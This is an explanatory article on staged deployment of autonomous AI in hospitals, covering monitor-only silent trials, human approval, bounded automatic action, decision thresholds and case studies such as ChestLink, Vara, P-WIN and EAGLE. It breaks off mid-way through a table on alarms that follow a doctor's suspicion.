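# Phased rollout of autonomous AI in hospitals and other critical settings: monitor-only operation, human approval and local validation

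## What a phased rollout of autonomous AI is

Most artificial intelligence in hospitals gives advice. It marks a spot on a scan or puts a risk score on a chart, and a doctor decides what to do. A smaller group of systems can also act, by renewing prescriptions (as in Utah's pilot schemes), signing off normal X-rays, changing drug doses or cutting suspicious computers off the hospital network. A phased rollout gives such a system authority in stages. The system first runs without affecting care. Next it proposes actions that a person must accept, and then it acts by itself on a defined set of cases. Before each step, the hospital compares the system's results with a target it set in advance, called an advancement criterion. The hospital can return the system to an earlier stage after an error, a change in performance or a software update.

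### One system through the stages

ChestLink, a product of the medical-imaging company Oxipit, analyses chest X-rays and writes reports for those that show nothing abnormal. To begin a deployment, Oxipit runs the software on up to a few years of the hospital's past X-rays and compares the results with the radiologists' original reports. This takes three weeks to three months and gives an estimate of the share of X-rays the system could handle alone at that hospital, which ranges from a few per cent to 60% depending on whether the patients come from primary care or a specialist centre.

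The first live stage is monitor-only mode, also called silent, shadow or passive mode. The system runs on live data and records what it would do, but it takes no action and doesn't show its output to the people giving care. For example, ChestLink marks the X-rays it would have reported as normal, while the radiologist reports every X-ray as usual. Staff from the company and the hospital then review the cases where the two disagree. Some disagreements are trivial, such as when a typing mistake in the radiologist's report looks like a missed finding. The hospital learns nothing if nobody reviews the output, although patients aren't harmed.

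In approval mode, the system proposes an action and a person must accept it before it happens. Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* describes pilot sites in Europe where ChestLink wrote preliminary reports, which staff at the hospital and the company monitored. A preliminary report remains a draft until a reader finalises it, and the reader can correct or reject it. Requiring approval is safer than letting the system act unless someone objects, but it can delay reports where readers are scarce. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the United Kingdom had waited more than 30 days for a report.

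Under bounded automatic action, the system acts without prior approval, but only on a defined set of cases and actions, and people are notified. ChestLink issues the final report itself when it rates an X-ray as free of abnormality with high confidence. It sends any X-ray with a suspected abnormality to the hospital's radiologist. This is an escalation, a handover to a person because the case falls outside the system's limits. Unlike under human approval, the report stands if nobody responds, and the treating doctor relies on it. The hospital learns what the system did from a dashboard and periodic summaries, which are better for finding patterns of errors than for catching a single wrong report. The remaining check on a single report is the doctor who requested the X-ray, who could ask for a radiologist's reading under the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose. They also want radiologists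 to report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI called normal, because the usual audits of discrepancies between readers stop working once no radiologist reads the image. In the United Kingdom, all this remains a proposal because the radiation rules require a human to sign the report.

Wider autonomy means a larger set of cases or actions, or fewer conditions on each. Oxipit has said its next steps are to report on a larger share of healthy patients, and then on certain abnormalities about which radiologists seldom disagree. At that point most output would reach the treating doctor without a specialist having looked at it. The people in charge could still switch the system off or return it to an earlier phase, but they would be controlling the service as a whole rather than individual decisions, and the system would keep running unless they intervened.

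In a newer product, the step back is automatic. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a European certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads every other examination. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, notes that the permission covers only organised screening, so it doesn't apply to a woman who comes in with a lump. A monitoring system tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, daily performance signals and the rates of cancer detection and recall at each site. When any of these leaves its set limits, the site goes back to full radiologist reading. This is the fallback state, the safe condition a system returns to when it fails, loses data or reaches a limit.

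The certificate covers autonomous use, but the company's main published study tested AI as an aid to radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, known as PRAIM, covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites, and 260,739 of them had AI-supported readings. Radiologists still read those mammograms, and each chose whether to use the software. PRAIM therefore cannot directly show how many cancers go unnoticed when no radiologist looks, and Constantin also criticises the difference in mode. VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), an investor's copy of the company's press release, presents PRAIM as an important part of the evidence for the certificate. MedTech Dive reports that the company funded the study. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt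 the autonomous mode straight away.

Names for the stages vary between suppliers and researchers, and the differences can matter. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes, but does not test, three levels of authority: monitoring and alerting, recommendations that people review, and limited direct participation in operations. The lowest level includes alerts, so it is not monitor-only if those alerts reach the people giving care. A hospital told that a product is "only monitoring" therefore has reason to ask who receives the output.

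### Four functions that a machine can take over

Calling ChestLink autonomous hides how uneven its automation is. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a low or high degree, more or less independently of the others.

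ChestLink gathers very little information. A radiographer takes the X-ray, and the software works from the image without the medical history that a radiologist would know. It analyses the image fully automatically, then chooses between reporting the X-ray as normal and leaving it to a radiologist. It already does all of this in monitor-only mode, where only the last function, carrying out the action, is missing. So a system can pass through every stage of a rollout without any change in how it analyses an image. The stages differ in who makes the choice and who acts on it.

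Other machines automate the four functions to different degrees. A bedside heart monitor gathers and analyses data continuously, but when the alarm sounds, a nurse decides what to do and does it. Early mammogram software marked a region for the radiologist to inspect. The next generation also judged how suspicious the region looked, which automated more of the analysis but still left the decision to the radiologist. An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor, works out a dose and delivers it, so all four functions are highly automated, but only for one drug and one main signal.

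Parasuraman and colleagues also set out a ten-point scale for how far a computer takes over choice and action. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, which is approval mode. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, which is bounded automatic action with notification. Because no response counts as agreement at level 6, a nurse who is busy with another patient when the time runs out agrees to the action without knowing about it. Designers may still present the veto window as human control, which it formally is.

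The same authors argued that automation changes people's work rather than merely replacing it. Radiology is a plausible example. Nash and colleagues expect that if software removes the normal X-rays, the remaining ones will be harder and more tiring to read. They also worry that radiologists who rarely see a normal image will become less sure of what one looks like.

### Healthcare-adjacent tools

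Healthcare-adjacent tools have no clinical purpose, but their actions can still interrupt care. Network security software may isolate a computer that carries scans to an operating theatre. Building controls regulate the airflow in isolation rooms. Pharmacy logistics software affects which ward runs out of a drug, and dispatch software affects which ambulance goes where. Whether any of these is legally a medical device depends largely on its intended use, which is what the maker says it is for.

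The stages and the four functions apply unchanged to these tools, but the harm reaches patients differently. A wrong X-ray report affects one patient, whereas the loss of a server may delay a whole department's work, and the notification may go to a technician who cannot tell which patients depend on the server.

*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) uses a related but narrower category, "operational AI", for software that improves scheduling, staffing, logistics or resource allocation. Network security does not fit easily into this category, and developers of security tools have little reason to register a clinical study. Trial registers are therefore a poor guide to how much automation of this kind hospitals already run.

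### How many studies reach each stage

For clinical tools the register is more informative. Rokach searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the public database of clinical studies run by the US government, and identified 8,532 AI studies registered by the end of April 2026. He sorted them on a four-level scale of integration and autonomy:

- Level 1: the system runs silently and the care team receives no output.
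- Level 2: the system gives advice and a clinician decides.
- Level 3: the system is part of the workflow, for example through automatic order entry or a change of triage route, and the design need not give a clinician the chance to override it in each case.
- Level 4: the system changes a treatment setting, such as an infusion rate, without a person authorising each change.

Rokach publishes a total only for Level 4, which has 184 studies, about 2% of the register's AI studies. The nearest figures for the lower stages come from his second scale, which rates the maturity of the evidence. On that scale, 1,802 studies (21%) tested a system silently on live data, 3,368 (39%) tested advice to clinicians or patients, and 3,259 (38%) used only past data.

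The two scales do not agree well. The maturity scale has its own label for semi-autonomous operation, but only six studies received it. Rokach blames inconsistent wording in the registry entries and considers 184 the more reliable number. Language models assigned most of the labels, which is another reason to treat the counts as approximate.

Even so, between 125 and 130 of the 184 Level 4 studies concern automated insulin delivery, which leaves fewer than 60 for the rest of medicine. Most of those concern systems that control anaesthesia, oxygen and ventilation, blood pressure or nerve stimulation, where a continuous signal from the body shows the effect of the machine's last action. The most ambitious is a randomised trial that compares anaesthetists with a learning program that sets each dose of a sedative during surgical abortion without an anaesthetist's input.

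The definition of Level 4 excludes programs that act without approval but change no treatment setting. ChestLink, which signs off normal X-rays, would therefore not qualify. Some of these programs probably sit in Level 2, where Rokach has a subcategory for output that triggers a clinical action without mandatory review. The figure of 184 is best read as a count of machines that adjust treatment by themselves, and the number of studies of bounded automatic action is likely to be higher.

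### Measures of accuracy

Studies on past data and silent studies mostly report a system's accuracy, using measures that are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. A false alarm, or false positive, is a flag on someone who does not have the disease.

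*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography software with the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms from the National Health Service. The table converts the study's rates into approximate counts for 10,000 women.

| Per 10,000 women | AI | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 93 | 75 |
| Cancers missed | 79 | 97 |
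| False alarms | 560 | 472 |
| Women without cancer cleared | 9,268 | 9,356 |
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 14% |

Both sensitivities look low, partly because the study followed the women for 39 months and so counted cancers found long after the mammogram. The AI flagged only 5.7% of the women without cancer, but these false alarms made up 86% of all its flags because so few of the women had cancer. If cancer were ten times rarer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of under 2%. In PRAIM, where radiologists made the final decision to recall a woman for further tests, the positive predictive value of recall was 17.9% with AI support and 14.9% without.

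Which error matters most depends on what the system is allowed to do. A radiologist may still catch some of the 79 missed cancers while the software only advises, but nobody looks for them once it closes unflagged cases by itself. Makers of such systems therefore set the threshold so that the software flags almost anything doubtful. For chest X-rays, Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivity above 99% at such thresholds and specificity between 28% and 67%, so a radiologist still has to read between a third and nearly three quarters of the normal X-rays.

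The saving also depends on the mix of patients. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of published studies, found an average sensitivity of 97.8%, but the share of X-rays that the software could handle alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, depending largely on how the researchers had chosen their patients. In the largest real-world sample, of more than half a million X-rays, the share was 54.8%. A threshold chosen on old data also does not always work at new sites. When researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 sites without letting it influence care, the data had shifted enough that the threshold needed resetting.

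## Why authority is extended in steps

An automatic action helps when the alarm that triggered it is true and does harm when the alarm is false. Whether a system should act automatically depends on how often its alarms are true and how large the benefit and harm are. A hospital can only guess at these before the system runs there, which is the main reason for extending authority in steps.

### The action threshold

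Let p be the probability that an alarm is true. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true alarm and H the harm of acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. The average gain from acting is pB and the average loss is (1 − p)H. Acting pays when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

p > H/(H + B)

The doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in 1975 to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

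Suppose that security software detects signs of infection on a computer and can disconnect it from the hospital network. If the computer is a clerk's laptop and the alarm is false, the clerk loses an hour's work. If H is 1 and B is 20, in any common unit, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If the computer is the server that delivers laboratory results, a mistaken disconnection could delay treatment on every ward. With H at 200 and B still at 20, the threshold is 200/220, or about 91%. These numbers are invented, but thresholds for medical treatment vary just as widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

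An alarm with a 60% chance of being true would justify disconnecting the laptop but not the server. If the hospital set a single threshold of 5% for the whole product, the software could cut off the laboratory on alarms that are mostly false. A threshold of 91% would leave many infected laptops connected. The hospital therefore has to set the software's authority separately for each action. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) makes a similar point about software that helps write radiology reports. Transcribing speech and suggesting a finding carry different risks, so the paper calls for hospitals to validate each function separately.

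The formula's inputs are hard to get. A confidence score of 0.9 means p is 90% only if about nine in ten alarms with that score turn out to be true at that hospital. B and H also involve value judgements. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues note in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds looked implausible compared with the ones they use in practice. Their revised model includes a weight for how much the patient minds the harm. Doubling that weight in the laptop example would raise the threshold from 5% to about 9%.

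Approval mode adds the option of asking a person. Pauker and Kassirer described a similar middle option in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), where the doctor withholds treatment below a lower threshold, treats above an upper one, and orders a test in between. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied the same structure to an email assistant that could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting, or open the calendar without asking.

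Suppose asking a person takes 1 unit of staff time, and the person answers at once and is always right. For the laboratory server, the software should then ignore the alarm when p is below 5%, ask when p is between 5% and 99.5%, and act alone when p is higher. The 91% threshold is therefore too low whenever a good reviewer is available, because it comes from comparing acting only with doing nothing. For the laptop, asking is as much of a burden as the mistake it would prevent, so the software should never ask.

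Real reviewers make mistakes. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that must choose a repair after a failure and can ask a person one question. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 5%. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong repair and 3 for a question, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. If the penalty for a question is 6, that threshold falls to 24%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

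### What each stage reveals

Tests on past data use records already collected and often cleaned. In monitor-only mode, the system receives live data, in which results can arrive late, under the wrong label or not at all. Missing paperwork can stop a system even if its model is good. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks the actions an AI assistant proposes when arranging a patient's care, such as a move to a nursing facility. In a laboratory test on stored and synthetic records, the software approved none of the proposed actions, partly because the records lacked screening forms, insurance details and contact details.

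Monitor-only operation also measures the local error rate, which gives an estimate of p for this hospital's patients and equipment. It can't show how staff will react to the output, because they don't see it. Approval mode shows whether staff read the proposals, which ones they reject and how long they take to decide, and so how much of a burden asking for approval is.

The hospital can't observe an action's effects, which determine B and H, until somebody carries it out. In monitor-only mode, the hospital sees what happened to patients under usual care and has to guess what would have happened if the system had cut the dose. Approval mode provides some evidence of these effects, but only for the actions that people accepted, which are probably the better ones. Once the system acts alone, the hospital also finds out what happens when nobody removes the bad proposals, when several actions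 come at once, and when staff stop watching the cases the system handles. A stage with few cases provides little evidence about rare errors, however long it lasts.

### Reversibility and the speed of harm

The harm from a mistake depends partly on how long it goes uncorrected. Wrongly disconnecting a laptop from the network does almost no harm if it is reconnected after ten minutes, whereas nobody can take back an injected drug. An X-ray wrongly reported as normal falls between these cases. The hospital can correct the report at any time, but the patient has gone home and nobody has a reason to look at the image again. An action is reversible in practice only if someone is likely to find the mistake before it does damage.

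Finding a mistake usually takes longer than stopping the system. In bench tests, Wu and colleagues' emergency stop took effect in about a tenth of a millisecond. Their design checks for a failed delivery or a missing acknowledgement as soon as the event occurs, and can stop an action already under way. Drift, or worse results in one group of patients, becomes visible only over a longer period, after the actions are complete. The software can then reduce its future authority, but it can't undo those actions.

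When a fault is slow to appear, the hospital limits the damage by limiting how many actions the system takes. A system that acts 50 times a day and is reviewed once a month could repeat the same fault about 1,500 times before anyone noticed, compared with about 150 times at five actions a day. This is a reason to start with a small set of cases even when the results from approval mode look good.

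Wu and colleagues also require more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse or involve very ill patients, such as changes to medication. They suggest starting with a cautious cutoff of 0.9, which each hospital unit would adjust while the software runs in monitor-only mode. High-risk orders stay as drafts until a clinician signs them.

Errors can also build on one another. If software records the wrong weight for a patient and no one reviews the entry, a second program that uses it to calculate a dose will get the dose wrong too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a model of how many actions to leave unreviewed. When the expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, the lowest-cost policy is still to review about a fifth of actions. When the harm is four fifths of the review cost, the lowest-cost policy is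 to review almost all of them. The exact shares depend on how fast errors are assumed to spread, but the model gives a reason to stop short of full autonomy even for low-stakes work.

### Drug trials and aviation

The best-known precedent for staging is the testing of new drugs, which limits how many people are exposed to a drug while little is known about it. Phase 1 usually gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands.

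An advantage of AI over drugs is that it can run in monitor-only mode, whereas a drug can't be tested on patients without giving it to them. In other ways, phased rollout of AI provides less assurance than drug trials. A tablet is the same in every hospital and from year to year, but a software update or a new scanner can change how an AI system behaves. A phase 3 trial also has a control group, so it can show whether patients do better. A hospital that only checks an AI system against an advancement criterion learns whether the system met the target, which is weaker evidence.

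Aviation sorts automation by the role left to the human. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), describes four levels:

- Level 0: AI gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision.
- Level 1: AI assists a person.
- Level 2: AI takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight.
- Level 3: AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

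EASA wants the evidence to match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A tool needs formal qualification when people rely on its unchecked output in safety-related work, but may not need it if someone independently checks all of its output. By the same principle, a hospital should ask for more evidence when it removes the reviewer, even though the software hasn't changed. EASA adds that a human in the loop also needs training and a workable way to override the system and recover.

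EASA has also refused to go further when the evidence fell short. In June 2025 it paused progress towards letting a single pilot fly large airliners because current cockpits do not make one pilot as safe as two, according to Aviation A2Z's *EASA Halts Single Pilot Ops Research Amid Safety and Tech Gaps* (2025).

EASA's levels are categories of system, however, and a product doesn't have to pass through them in order. Aircraft of one type are much more alike than hospitals are, so approval of a type covers more of what matters. The AI rules also have no record of results yet. EASA (2026) did not release draft guidance on Level 3 for comment until June. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to comments on its first proposed AI regulations, and that a second proposal would apply those regulations to particular parts of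 aviation.

### Frameworks proposed in 2026

Researchers proposed several schemes of this kind for clinical AI in 2026. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* lists six levels, from no AI to AI that does everything without human involvement. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* lists three levels. At the top level, a system runs a whole workflow, from checking image quality through diagnosis to scheduling the follow-up. According to the paper, no current system fully does this. ChestLink covers only part of that workflow.

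Besides defining levels of authority, a hospital has to decide when to move a system from one to the next. Zabolotnii and colleagues suggest measurements that could help, such as the share of AI outputs that reviewers change and the average time a review takes, but they leave the acceptable values to later work. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for AI agents in general, is more specific about the transitions. An agent holds authority separately for each skill and cannot promote itself. Most promotions need evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, whereas demotion is automatic when quality falls. This asymmetry makes sense because a mistaken promotion may hurt someone, which is worse than the extra review caused by a mistaken demotion. The first promotion, out of observation, needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. That is too lax for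 a hospital, which should also want evidence of competence at that point.

Wu and colleagues at Duke University give the most detailed clinical version. Their software uses the same three stages as ChestLink but allows automatic action only on defined, low-risk administrative tasks. Its authority applies separately to each type of task, version of the procedure and hospital unit. Near-misses, delays or unequal results between patient groups trigger an automatic step back.

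None of these proposals includes a test of whether staging reduces harm. Wu and colleagues state that they do not claim a safety benefit. They inserted 1,500 faults into proposed actions, and the software caught 91% of those in synthetic records and 87% in records from real patients. But they derived the fault types from the software's own rules, so the test reveals little about errors that would occur naturally.

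A planned trial at Duke would move hospital units from usual care to the new software in random order, first in monitor-only mode and then in approval mode. The main outcomes are the time taken to place a patient and how much work staff have to redo. The trial would not include automatic action, and no group would skip the early stages. It could show whether the software is better than usual care, but testing the staging would require comparing hospitals that go through the stages with hospitals that don't.

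### Objections to staging

The most serious objection to extending authority in steps is that patients die during the delay if the tool works. Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of saving two lives a month at a hospital and a 20% chance of causing two deaths a month. Three months in monitor-only mode would then lead to an average of 3.6 more deaths than immediate use. With even odds the average difference is zero, and with worse odds the wait saves lives. The objection therefore holds for tools with good evidence behind them, and a hospital should shorten the early stages for those. It can also move quickly to approval mode, which gives patients much of the benefit while the hospital is still learning. A long wait is easiest to justify when the evidence comes from other hospitals with different patients, or when mistakes would be hard to reverse.

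Stages can also become permanent. A manager who approves the next step may be blamed if something goes wrong, while nobody hears about the patients whom advancing sooner would have helped. Dhar, Singh and Manikonda (2026), in *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms*, cite surveys in which only about 30% of healthcare AI pilots reached routine use. The evidence is weak because the figure is second-hand, covers pilots of every kind and comes from company executives who propose their own platform as the remedy. Some of those pilots probably deserved to end. To keep a rollout from stalling, the hospital can set a decision date along with the criterion for advancing. On that date it promotes the system, withdraws it or records what evidence is still missing. Staying in approval mode can be the right outcome, as it would be for the laboratory server at almost any level of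 accuracy.

The last objection is that human approval can come too late to stop a fast threat such as ransomware. This is a valid reason to let the software act alone at a lower threshold, but only down to a limit. If waiting for an answer loses half the benefit of disconnecting the laboratory server, the software should act alone once p reaches about 95%, down from 99.5%. If the answer always comes too late, asking is useless and the threshold returns to 91%. Delay alone can't justify a lower threshold than that, because a mistaken disconnection still does as much harm.

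However, a fast threat may also raise B. If an infected server would let the attack reach the whole hospital, B might be 200, which lowers the threshold to 50%. The hospital can also reach that threshold with B at 20 by choosing a milder action in advance. For example, blocking the server's outside connections while laboratory results continue to reach the wards might reduce H to 20.

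## Monitor-only operation

Researchers call a planned evaluation in monitor-only mode a silent trial. It poses little risk to patients, but the results can be misleading, especially for a system meant to warn staff of something they may already have noticed. Security software has an equivalent passive mode, but the trials below all concern clinical tools.

### A silent trial step by step

The program P-WIN estimates the risk that a child in intensive care will soon need resuscitation, a heart-lung machine, an emergency dose of adrenaline or an unplanned breathing tube. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a 90-day silent trial of the program at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, covering 1,005 patients.

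Before such a trial starts, the team freezes the model version and the alarm threshold. If either changes during the trial, the results mix data from different systems. A threshold picked after seeing the results will also look better than it is. P-WIN's threshold came from records from 2021 and 2022, in which it had detected 80% of these emergencies.

Engineers then connect the system to the live data it would use in practice. P-WIN used 550 items in the electronic health record, such as drug doses and laboratory results, and made a new prediction for each patient every 30 minutes.

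Running a model on live data can expose faults that have nothing to do with medicine. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, researchers trained a model to identify from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUROC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the score fell from 0.90 on past images to 0.50 on new ones, where the model classified every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for the side of the kidney barely helped. Most of the drop occurred because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the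 team converted the new images, the score rose to 0.85, and a retrained version scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

During the trial, the system stores each output where the clinical team can't see it. P-WIN's predictions, for example, went to a research server and never entered the health record. The system also stores the time, model version and input data for each output. The time shows whether the prediction came early enough to be useful. The trial team also needs to decide beforehand what to do if the log reveals a danger that clinical staff have missed. Telling them may help the patient, but that case is then no longer monitor-only.

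Someone must then establish what happened to each patient without using the system's output. The Philadelphia team identified emergencies from a cardiac arrest database, a patient registry and medication records. For a system such as ChestLink, the easiest comparison is with the radiologist's report. This measures only concordance, the share of cases in which the system and a human reviewer reach the same decision, so a case in which both miss a tumour counts as a success.

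A better reference is a test that neither the software nor the doctor has influenced. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested EAGLE, which predicts from a scanned slide of a lung tumour whether the cancer has an EGFR gene mutation, against full genetic sequencing, which took a median of 18 days. The reference must also describe the patient at the right moment. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model for estimating how well the heart pumps looked less accurate when the comparison ultrasound came more than two days late. The heart may have changed in the meantime.

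The comparison should include the methods the hospital already uses. P-WIN detected 73% of 99 emergencies between one and 24 hours beforehand. The unit's existing rule-based tool detected 39%, and staff identified 23% at their twice-daily meetings on high-risk patients.

Averages can hide the worst errors, so people also review each serious one. P-WIN missed two of the ten cardiac arrests, and the older tool or the staff had flagged both. A hospital that replaced its existing methods with P-WIN would lose those warnings. Some of EAGLE's false positives had related mutations in other genes, and some of the samples that had the EGFR mutation but received low scores were mostly blood. The EAGLE paper suggests that samples with little tumour may need separate handling, which in practice means an escalation rule.

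### STEP, software for running the trial

Much of the work in a silent trial is bookkeeping. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this bookkeeping for digital pathology, in which a computer analyses scanned slides of tissue. At set intervals, the software searches for new eligible cases, sends each slide to the AI model and later collects the result. It logs each event, so the team can tell whether a prediction is missing because the slide was unavailable or because the model failed.

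The searches cover overlapping periods, so the software could analyse and count a slide twice. STEP therefore gives each job a code based on the slide's identity and location and the model's name and version. If the code already exists, STEP skips the slide. A failed job can run again under a separate code, so the failure stays on record. Because the version is part of the code, results from an updated model can't be mistaken for results from the frozen one.

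Separate modules called adapters connect the software to local systems. A hospital with a different laboratory database can write a new adapter without changing the rest. Three institutions, two in New York and one in Munich, have used STEP to run EAGLE. This shows that the design can work in different hospitals. But the paper gives no failure rates, accuracy results or estimates of time saved, so there is no evidence yet that STEP makes silent trials cheaper or more reliable.

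### What to measure besides accuracy

A prediction has to arrive in time for someone to use it. P-WIN took a median of eight minutes to fetch the data and finish its predictions, but 18 runs took more than half an hour, by which time the next run was due. EAGLE's result was ready a median of 44 minutes after the molecular laboratory registered the sample, compared with about two days for the laboratory's rapid test.

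Missing data may not produce an obvious error. When a request to the Philadelphia records failed, P-WIN reused the last values it had. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a more worrying case in BEACON, a system that predicts circulatory failure. Its risk score could fall because the laboratory results were old, and a doctor might take the lower score as a sign of recovery even though the patient had no recent blood test. A silent trial should therefore record whether each input is present and how old it is.

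Coverage is the share of eligible patients for whom the system produces a usable output. In live use at the Montreal Heart Institute, Kadoury and colleagues found that 92 of 607 jobs failed, all because the imaging study did not contain the type of image the model needed. Accuracy figures usually leave out such failures. If a model detects 90% of disease in the cases it analyses but analyses only 85% of cases, it detects about 77% of the disease overall, assuming the disease is equally common in the cases it does not analyse. The hospital also has to find out whether the failed jobs involved patients who needed an answer or studies the software should never have picked up.

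The number of alarms determines how much work the system would create. P-WIN raised an average of 0.21 alarms per patient per day, or roughly 20 a day for the unit's 96 or so children. An emergency followed only 4% of alarms, so about one of those 20 would be true. Tweedy and colleagues accept that 4% may be too low for alarms that interrupt staff. It would also rule out most automatic actions, because under the action threshold H/(H + B), acting on an alarm with a 4% chance of being true is worthwhile only if the benefit is more than 24 times the harm.

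The stored scores also let the team work out how other thresholds would have performed. At a threshold that produced no more alarms than the older tool, P-WIN would still have detected 61% of emergencies. A threshold chosen this way needs testing on new cases. The EAGLE team chose its cutoffs on nearly 400 earlier samples and then tested them on 197 new ones. EAGLE would rule the mutation out below a lower cutoff and report it as likely above an upper one, and the laboratory would run its rapid test on samples in between. The most cautious pair of cutoffs would have avoided 18% of rapid tests on the new samples, compared with 25% on the earlier ones. The least cautious pair would have avoided 43%, as expected. No patient skipped a test because of EAGLE during the study.

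Results for small groups of patients are often inconclusive. P-WIN detected 83% of emergencies in white patients and 57% in black patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and Tweedy and colleagues describe the model as fair. However, only 15 black patients had an emergency, too few to rule out a large gap. A hospital should treat the model's fairness as unproven and keep measuring it, particularly if its patients differ from Philadelphia's.

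### Published trials and Project CANAIRI

In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues searched three databases for silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. They found 891 articles and included 75 in the review. The trials came from 16 countries, according to the STEP paper.

Most of the articles reported technical measures such as AUROC and positive predictive value. Far fewer checked the outputs against an independently established truth in the clinic, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The articles also included relatively little about how people would use the systems or about involving patients and staff. Researchers used different names for these trials and ran them for different reasons, which makes the results hard to compare. The review found no formal guidelines. Tikhomirov adds in Adelaide University's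 *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials focused on measures that weren't clinically useful.

The review covers only published trials, which probably show better results than average. Melissa McCradden of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML) calls the silent trial at the Toronto children's hospital, where she used to work, the "algorithm graveyard" in AIML's *Project CANAIRI*. Researchers may never write up the models that fail there.

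McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, which aims to write the missing guidance. The project proposes a broader "translational trial" that would also examine how staff work with the system, whether it fits the hospital's operations, what it costs, and which legal and ethical problems it raises. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) adds data security, local fairness and patient involvement to the list. The project plans to study current practice, survey experts and then produce practical guides for hospitals, according to AIML's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025). In February 2026 the project was still developing the guidance, and McCradden wanted silent trials to become mandatory.

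Researchers can't study how staff work with a system during monitor-only operation, but they can let clinicians try it on past cases, away from patient care. The Toronto team involved clinicians and patient representatives in designing its interface and sent families a questionnaire. Of the 44 who replied, 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care. Those who didn't support it were worried about losing contact with the doctor or felt they knew too little about AI.

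### Alarms that follow the doctor's suspicion

A system can predict an emergency accurately without giving clinicians any new information. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and orders a blood test. The order appears in the health record, and a model can learn that patients with such orders often turn out to have sepsis. Its alarm comes hours before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis, but after the doctor first suspected it.

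Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, explain why standard checks miss this problem. Those checks look for information that didn't exist at the time of the prediction, such as a diagnosis entered at discharge. Here the order really was in the record. The authors divide the apparent warning time into two parts:

event time − alarm time = (recognition time − alarm time) + (event time − recognition time)

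Only the first part gives the doctor new warning. The table applies the formula to two invented patients, using the time of the blood test order as the time of recognition.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 08:30 | 10:30 |
| Doctor orders blood test | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Patient meets sepsis criteria | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| Alarm before criteria | 5 h 30 min | 3 h 30 min |
| Alarm before doctor's order | 1 h 30 min | −30 min |

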